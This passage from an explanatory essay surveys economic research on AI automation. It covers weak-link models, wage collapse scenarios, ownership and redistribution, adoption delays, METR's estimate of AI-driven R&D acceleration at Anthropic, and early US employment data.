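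| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No human limit | No human limit | No human limit |

A more flexible economy gains more from partial automation, but people still limit its output until the last task goes.

The model also explains how machines could take over more and more work for two centuries without pushing workers' pay towards zero. When machines make something cheaply, its price falls, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up doing a vanishingly small share of the tasks but still receive about two-thirds of all income.

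More recently, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied the idea to today's economy and found surprisingly small gains. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If AI did everything that software now does, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5, or by less than 1 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI did half of all the work people are paid for, also in unlimited amounts, output would rise by about 18 per cent.

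These figures differ from those in the table because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of every other task fixed, so displaced workers don't move to the work that remains. By the same formula, if the displaced half of the workforce moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be nearly 50 per cent. In the bicycle economy, the entire gain comes from people moving, so output would not rise if they did nothing with the time AI saved them.

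The result also depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI in half of all paid work would raise output by 50 per cent without anyone moving to other work. If σ is 0.75, output would more than triple. A low value may be right for the next few years but too low for the next fifty, because people can redesign production to avoid a scarce task. For instance, factory owners who can't find enough skilled welders may switch to a design that needs no welding.

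Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change as automation speeds up the research that leads to more automation. In one version, all machines keep improving at the pace typical of US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and for about 75 years it makes no visible difference whether a few tasks will always need people. In the other version, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

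No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the date is best read as the point where the model breaks down. The slow version also relies on shaky data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how much of each industry's work machines had taken over in the past, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

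People who expect rapid progress object mainly to the assumption about how fast automation will come. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a version Jones presented in which the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040, and instead predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. These disputes are separate, since someone could fully accept weak links and still expect explosive growth in the 2030s if they thought AI would remove the last of them by then.

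Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at programming could add little to output and still help someone hack the financial system.

### The race between automation and investment

Machines in the bicycle economy were so plentiful that they cost almost nothing. If machines are scarce, wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people.

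In a simple example, an economy has 100 tasks, 100 people and 900 machines, each as fast as a person. When the machines can do 90 of the tasks, ten machines work on each of those and ten people work on each of the other ten, which is a good balance. If AI becomes able to do five more tasks before anyone builds more machines, the 900 machines have to cover 95 tasks, while the five tasks left to people have twenty people each. Moving half of the people back to work alongside the machines restores the balance. Employers can then swap a person for a machine, so people earn only what employers would pay for a machine's work, even though nobody has automated the last five tasks.

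In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh analyse this race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. In their model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing power, then move up the ranking as computing power grows.

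The long-run path of wages depends on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do. If there is, as one would expect if the brain is a finite computer, machines can do all of them after a finite time, and wages collapse. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain that only people can do. Wages can then rise forever, provided that hard tasks are common enough for investment to keep up with automation.

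Korinek and Suh also answer the claim that people will move on to new kinds of work. They divide jobs into much smaller tasks, at the level of basic mental operations. The new job of "prompt engineering", for example, consists of old operations such as deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. This is a more detailed version of the earlier argument that new jobs mostly recombine old skills. Its weak point is that combining the operations may itself be difficult.

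The table summarises their four simulations. The two AGI scenarios, in which machines can do every task, are based on a 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
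| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. The wage falls to what a worker could produce in an economy with no machines. This is a little over a third of the initial wage, because the simulated economy starts with machines doing 61 per cent of its tasks.

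The bout of automation is the scenario closest to AI that can do office work but not plumbing. Wages recover because people keep building machines until human work is scarce again. But nine years is a large part of a career, and the recovery depends on some hard tasks remaining that displaced workers can do.

That last condition matters. Most of the paper treats workers as interchangeable, but one extension limits how difficult a task each worker can do. As machines surpass more workers' limits, a shrinking group earns rising wages, and everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. AI that can do almost every task could therefore greatly benefit a few workers, such as some surgeons, while leaving most people much worse off.

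Korinek and Suh also consider what would happen if a government slowed automation. In their baseline AGI scenario, wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. Output would be only slightly lower at first, but the gap would widen until the economy was producing a tiny fraction of what it could have. Reserving some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, would have a similar effect if there were enough of these jobs.

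### Work that growth doesn't depend on

Treating every task as essential implies that an economy could lose almost all of its potential output because people insisted on human priests. That seems odd, since car factories would run well without priests.

The economist Pascual Restrepo drops that assumption in "We Won't be Missed", which separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Hospitality, the arts and judicial work may be supplementary, and he suspects that academic economics is too.

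He assumes that AI can do all work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. All bottleneck work is then eventually automated. If a bottleneck task were left to people, it would hold back everything else, and its value would rise until automating it was worthwhile. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

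This is less worrying than theahura's scenario, since a human waiter might never lose the job. But the waiter's pay won't necessarily rise, because it has the same kind of ceiling as the human teacher's in the earlier example, and that ceiling stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, therefore shrinks towards zero. If *H* is the computing power needed to replace every worker and *Q* is the computing power of all the machines, the labour share can be no higher than

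*H*/(*Q* + *H*)

Workers get at most half of all income when there is as much computing power as it would take to replace everyone, and at most 1 per cent when there is 99 times that much.

Reaching that point could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could replace at most 100,000 people. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and capacity has grown quickly since then. AI may also need much less computation than a brain does for most jobs. Still, years could pass between AI learning to do all human work and there being enough computers to do it.

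How workers experience the change depends on whether AI's abilities or plentiful computing power comes first. Restrepo finds that if AI can already do the work but computers are scarce, automation is gradual and total wages rise along the way. If computers are plentiful and each new ability goes into use at once, pay can jump up or down. For example, as AI takes over ledgers and tax returns from the accountant described earlier, her advice on risk might become the one thing firms can't get from a machine, and her pay could rise for years. It would then fall suddenly once AI could give that advice too.

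These results could change depending on what robots can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that when σ is 1 and machines can never do one essential physical task, workers keep a fixed share of income however much computing power there is. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where σ is 0.3, the workers' share in such a case rises towards 100 per cent. A single essential task that AI can't do may therefore determine whether workers eventually receive nearly all income or nearly none.

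### Land, energy and materials

Once human labor no longer limits output, other inputs will. Bicycles need metal, factories need land, and both factories and computers need energy. These limits slow growth, but they don't help workers the way a human skill that AI lacks does.

Without them, wages would have a floor. The bicycle worker can't earn less than one bicycle a day, because she could always build one on her own. Restrepo applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. If wages fell below their level before AI, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so total wages can't fall below that level. The floor is low, though, because the people in his model had no machines to help them before AI.

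The argument fails once the zone needs land and energy, because its members would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI could help people get more energy and use land better. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, which would help farmers who own their fields but not tenants.

Korinek and Suh get a more pessimistic result when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model. Each new machine then adds less to output than the one before, and eventually building more stops being worthwhile. Automation outpaces investment, and wages fall to the level of the return on a machine, even when complexity is unbounded and some tasks always need people. If the resource accounts for a tenth of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years and reach their lowest point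 after about 25.

Output could still grow enormously before reaching these limits. If fixed resources account for a tenth of output in the usual formula, multiplying everything else by ten still multiplies output by almost eight. If AI finds ways to use less metal or land per bicycle, output can grow further before it reaches the limit.

### Forecasts from 0.1 to 30 per cent

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The article attributes the gap to different assumptions about which tasks AI can do, whether institutions will let it do them, and whether it can automate innovation. The first and third concern how much of people's work AI can do, and the second concerns delays in adoption.

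Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, is at the low end of the forecasts. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by 0.71 per cent in total over ten years. He divides work into easy tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to reach it, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right candidate. He expects AI to affect tasks worth only about 5 per cent of output, so his estimate implies that AI would make those tasks about 14 per cent more productive.

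The estimate follows if the 5 per cent figure is right, but that figure looks like its weakest part. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are quite different from hiring the right candidate, but AI's rapid progress on them makes it difficult to defend a fixed boundary between easy and hard tasks for a whole decade. Jones and Tonetti note that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

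Korinek and Suh's simulations produce growth of 18 per cent a year, about 250 times the yearly equivalent of Acemoglu's figure, which is 0.71 per cent over ten years. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it compares the yearly rate with the ten-year total. The two figures hardly conflict, since they rest on different assumptions. Acemoglu forecasts what AI will do in the next decade if it affects a small part of the economy. Korinek and Suh work out what follows if machines can do everything, and they don't say how likely that is.

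The highest growth forecasts come from an argument about feedback. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask in *Explosive growth from AI automation* whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. An increase from 3 to 30 per cent a year would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to less than three.

The argument starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea at the same time. Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output even if nobody invents anything. But twice as many workers also have more ideas, so output should more than double. Today the feedback from higher output to more workers is weak, because a richer country can't just buy more people. If AI can replace workers, a country can spend its extra output on more AI workers, which produce more ideas and still more output to spend on AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the number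 of AI workers could grow very quickly, and that automating many tasks within a short period would itself cause a burst of growth.

They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find none decisive. They also warn against being confident that growth will explode, because no one knows much about future regulation or supplies of land, energy and capital.

As with factories that copy themselves, any job in the loop that still needs people would limit the pace. The explosive-growth argument is therefore another version of the last-task argument, which is why forecasts of 30 per cent growth sound absurd to someone who expects people to keep doing even a modest amount of the work.

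Automating research may matter less than automating production. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would speed up dramatically if machines could do all production, and so build more machines, even if they did no research. Automating research would make the change faster, but might not cause it alone. In Restrepo's model, AI does all scientific work, but growth stays steady rather than exploding because he assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. People who predict an explosion expect AI to build computer factories faster and faster, a possibility his model leaves out. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models of this kind and calls their predictions "radically assumption-sensitive".

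### Who owns the machines

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but nobody becomes poor, because the model has a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the machines. That household gains far more as an owner than it loses in wages.

Real households differ much more in what they own than in what they earn. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US inequality on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. Each person has only one brain to work with but can own any number of shares and leave them to their children. As wages shrink, the distribution of income becomes more like that of wealth.

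In Growiec and colleagues' model, output needs physical equipment, including computers and robots, and a person or an AI to direct it. Once AI can do all the directing and companies can copy it onto any computer, equipment becomes the scarce input, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent. The researchers conclude that lasting redistribution has to share out the income from equipment. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the equipment, or a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. A basic income that relied on taxing wages would run short of money when people needed it most.

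A national government can do this only if it can tax the owners. In a country that rents its AI and robots from abroad, much of the income leaves the country. Growiec and colleagues point out that for its residents, this is no different from AI systems owning themselves and keeping the proceeds.

Savings from wages also help to pay for automation at first, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can reduce its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, look for the point, which they call "breakaway", at which income from machines is enough to pay for further automation without any savings from workers. Breakaway can come even while further automation is reducing total output, because automation also shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, who can use it to buy more machines.

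Workers don't necessarily become poorer at breakaway. If AI complements human work more than it replaces it, total wages can keep rising. Edhan and Hellman also describe a path on which most human jobs disappear while pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises, so total wages could collapse without average pay falling. Most people would have to buy shares in the machines out of their wages, so they have a reason to start before wages fall, as does any government that wants to spread ownership widely.

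## Whether full capability would make change fast

The more slowly capable AI spread through the economy, the longer people would have to prepare for falling wages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread to take decades, however good the AI is. They describe four stages between a laboratory breakthrough and a change in how people work and live, each with its own causes of delay.

### The four stages

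The process begins when researchers improve what AI can do. Computing power and money limit how fast they can do this. A lack of suitable graphics chips, for example, held back neural networks. AI companies have also started to keep more of their discoveries to themselves, which makes it harder for outsiders to build on them.

Companies then turn the new capability into products, which have to work under conditions nobody tested. Epic, a US medical records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting something doctors already knew.

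Early adoption comes next, as individuals learn when a product is useful and when to distrust it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is especially slow where mistakes do serious harm. They looked at about fifty ways institutions use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since complex models are harder to check. But complex models may also be hardly any better at predicting what people will do, which would have given institutions little reason to switch.

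The last stage is structural adaptation, in which firms reorganise, governments rewrite laws and workers retrain. This is where electricity took so long.

### How factories adopted electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882. At the time, a typical factory had one large steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts and pulleys connected the shaft to every machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners crowded the machines around the engine, often on several floors. The whole system had to run even if only one machine was in use.

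Many factory owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little, and few others saw a reason to switch. In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new factory, and it made no sense to scrap an old one that still earned money. Managers also had to learn by experiment how to run the new factories, whose workers had more autonomy and needed different training. Electricity also became much cheaper, which helped. By 1920, motors supplied more than half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly over the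 next decade. The economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, compared this long wait to the wait for gains from computers.

### What an AI that can do everything would change

The best reply is that the comparison with electricity fails if AI can do everything people do, because the delays in electrification came largely from work that people had to do. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, so people had to, and it took them decades. An AI with full human capabilities could develop the products, plan the reorganisation and do most of the work involved. If the managers of an established firm refused to change, someone could use the same AI to start a rival with no old habits.

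Scott Alexander made the broadest version of this argument in his reply for the AI Futures Project, predicting that self-improving AI would make today's supposed limits irrelevant. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and has debated both Narayanan and Kapoor, co-wrote a more detailed version in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the US and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where AI can direct the building of robot factories without the usual bureaucratic delays. Ajeya Cotra, in her 2025 conversation with Narayanan for the magazine *Asterisk*, was more concerned with what AI companies might do internally, without having to wait for customers to adopt anything.

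The reply works well for the accountant's firm, even if replacing her might otherwise take thirty years. An AI that can do everything could sort the firm's old records in days, and a rival firm wouldn't have to wait for senior partners to retire. Only the regulators would still be slow. Accountancy also needs little equipment, so the firm's owners would lose less by abandoning their old methods than factory owners did.

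New firms still face delays. People were free to build all-electric factories in the 1880s, but nobody yet knew how such a factory should work. AI could probably work that out much faster. Winning customers would be harder, because a new auditor needs ten years to build a ten-year record of sound audits. Some clients would hire a firm without that record if it charged less, but a bank or a hospital might not.

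### Limits outside AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on the speed of change lie outside AI systems, so better AI doesn't remove them. This is much truer of some limits than others. The table sorts the main limits, assuming an AI that can do all human work, including physical work.

| Cause of delay | What the AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Developing products | Write, test and repair them | Finding faults that appear only in real use |
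| Tacit knowledge | Learn it on the job | Getting access to each workplace |
| Reorganising firms | Plan the change or staff a rival | Persuading owners and customers |
| Buildings, chips and power | Design and build them | Construction, mining and permits |
| Clinical trials | Choose drugs, recruit volunteers, analyse results | Seeing how patients respond |
| Law and politics | Draft rules and predict their effects | Getting people to agree |

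Even a small part that AI can't speed up has a large effect. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a process *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including four years in which patients take it and doctors watch for effects. An AI that did everything else instantly would cut the total to four years, so development would be only 2.5 times as fast, however capable the AI was.

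However, that delay applies to each drug separately. If AI found a thousand promising drugs at once, companies could test many of them side by side, and many new treatments could arrive after four years. The number of willing volunteers would limit this. Research that has to build on the results of earlier trials would also take longer, because the waits would add up.

Some of the waiting is also a choice. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their Covid vaccine on people in spring 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December, after a trial with about 44,000 participants. Governments and companies did this with money, urgency and overlapping stages, and hardly any help from AI. But the virus was spreading so widely that the trial could quickly show whether the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia might need many years to show whether the drug works, and shortening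 the trial would mean knowing less about it.

Law and politics are the hardest to classify. AI that does a job better than people may still be barred from doing it. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. Such limits could last for decades or disappear in a year. A government that feared falling behind a rival might waive its rules, as in *AI 2027*, while one facing angry voters might add new ones.

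Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that some limits on the speed of change would remain even if AI could do everything people can. But several of the limits they emphasise most, such as the time it takes to develop products and redesign firms, would mostly disappear. Change would probably be very uneven. Bookkeeping and software could change within a few years, while medicine and the courts might take decades.

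### Recursive self-improvement

Critics often treat recursive self-improvement as decisive because it could bring full capability much sooner. It also avoids most of the delays in the later stages. An AI company that uses its own models for research develops the technology, adopts it and has to adapt to it, all without needing outside customers. Most of the work also happens on computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think recursive self-improvement would matter less, because the stages after research would remain slow however fast research became. They also note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

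The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR spent about eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

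*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

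Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports two further reasons for caution. The acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look bigger. METR also says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

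The result still surprised people who know the field well. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and thought AI companies had been saying much the same for some time.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

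Cotra starts from the fact that models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find ways to use that power more efficiently. AI's help with research speeds up only the efficiency gains. If extra computing power accounts for a share *c* of normal progress, then making overall progress *R* times as fast requires efficiency to improve (*R* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as fast. If *R* is 2 and *c* is between a third and a half, this is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which matches her estimate.

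Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter about equally, so that making labour four times as productive only doubles the pace of discovery. The required speed-up in labour is therefore the square of the previous factor:

((*R* − *c*)/(1 − *c*))²

Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about 10. A tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is more useful than giving them ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

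The calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If *c* is a half, an overall acceleration of 1.1 implies that labour is only 1.4 times as productive, while an acceleration of 1.4 implies a factor of about 3, 2 implies about 9, and 2.9 implies about 23. The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from modest help to a complete change in how research works. The staff's reports don't narrow this down much, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

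Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound. Whether the loop of self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the speed of research, but the next round takes three times as much work. Each round then lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If the next round takes only 1.5 times as much work, each round lasts three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first round took a year, all the later rounds would then fit within the following three years. In practice, something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress before then.

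Extrapolating naively, Cotra finds that compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR's data can't establish that, because they cover a short period and mostly tasks with clear answers. So far, they also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI's role will grow gradually, though a doubling in about a year is faster than "gradual" suggests.

Even if AI rapidly sped up its own development, this would mostly affect when it becomes able to do everything people can do. A dementia trial would still have to wait for patients to age, even then. But delays that can be removed would end sooner, perhaps in many industries at once, leaving governments much less time to respond than they had with electricity.

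### How much people use AI

Adoption looks very fast when measured by number of users. By August 2024, about 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent three years after the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that most people used AI only occasionally. AI use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

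The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have since repeated the survey that produced those figures. By August 2025, about 55 per cent of working-age adults used generative AI, and workers used it for 5.7 per cent of work hours, up from 4.1 per cent in November 2024.

Data on AI use at work can support an expectation of either slow or fast change. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, people were using AI for only about 6 per cent of their work hours, but hours of use rose by almost 40 per cent in nine months. If that pace continued, AI would be in use for half of all work hours by about 2030. The low starting point is weak evidence of how widely AI will eventually be used, although growth of this kind usually slows before then.

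Some programmers already use AI so intensively that it is now hard to study them working without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up to its earlier trial, in which newer tools did seem to speed developers up. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected the work to go faster with AI, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. These developers are not typical of the workforce, but their experience shows how quickly a tool that works well can become hard to give up.

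Many of the developers also ran several AI agents at once, which makes hours of use a less reliable measure. If an accountant spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works all night, a survey of her time will record five minutes. But heavy use doesn't mean a firm has reorganised. An office where everyone uses a chatbot to write the same reports as before is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor. We can't tell from the number of users or their hours whether the slowest stage has begun.

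### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and measuring it is one of the lab's four lines of research.

They still doubt that current progress will lead there directly. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily checked results, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. They plan to keep repeating, with better models, the test in which reviewers rejected AI agents' research, so later results could publicly prove them wrong.

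Kapoor and colleagues keep their central claim about the speed of change, but they now put more emphasis on changing the limits on that speed than on pointing them out. When someone predicts that AI will cure most diseases, a sceptic can reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

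This makes the prediction that change will take decades less secure than it was in the original essay. If reformers speed up drug trials, licensing and the reorganisation of firms, AI's effects will arrive sooner, even if AI improves no faster. Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to provide stability during what they call a "turbulent period", which may be harder for institutions that change quickly enough to keep up with AI.

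## What employment data show so far

The US labour market doesn't look turbulent yet. In May 2026, Thompson thought the view of AI as a normal technology fitted much of the evidence, since economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Newer national figures look much the same, but young workers in some occupations are doing noticeably worse than other workers.

### National figures

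Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, who do much of the desk work AI is best at, the rate fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent.

Employers were adding few jobs, however. They had added an average of only 67,000 a month over the previous year, and they cut 6,000 in November. Slightly fewer people had jobs than a year before, so in the published figures unemployment fell because fewer people were looking for work. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) warns against reading much into one month and doubts that the labour force is really shrinking yet.

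*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which companies hire and dismiss few people. If AI is affecting jobs in such a market, the effect could easily fail to show up in the unemployment rate. A graduate whom an accountancy firm doesn't hire doesn't count as unemployed if she takes a job in a shop or stops looking for work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

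Productivity, or output per hour, rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about the average since the late 1940s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports growth over a single quarter as an annual rate, and quarterly figures vary a lot.

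Productivity may be growing faster where people use AI most. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, reports a calculation by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance has risen from 2.2 to 5.0 per cent a year since 2022. But productivity also rises when a company produces the same amount with fewer staff. Financial companies employ 129,000 fewer people than in May 2025, though this is less than 2 per cent of the industry's jobs and could have many causes other than AI.

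Some of the best evidence from outside the US comes from Denmark. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers there in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and that they could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Their data cover roughly the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could do much.

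### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford University economists that was first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The economists sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

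Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore lower by

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 per cent. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. The headline figure in the first edition was 13 per cent, but it came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at individual firms, so the rise from 13 to 19 overstates how much the gap has grown.

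Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In exposed jobs, firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge people can learn from textbooks than knowledge they gain through practice. A new accountant has mostly textbook knowledge, while her manager has also learned a lot on the job.

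Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and other researchers have proposed other explanations. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and may have hurt some AI-exposed industries more. The spread of remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners. The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for either factor, but another team, using online professional profiles, found that remote work explained much of it.

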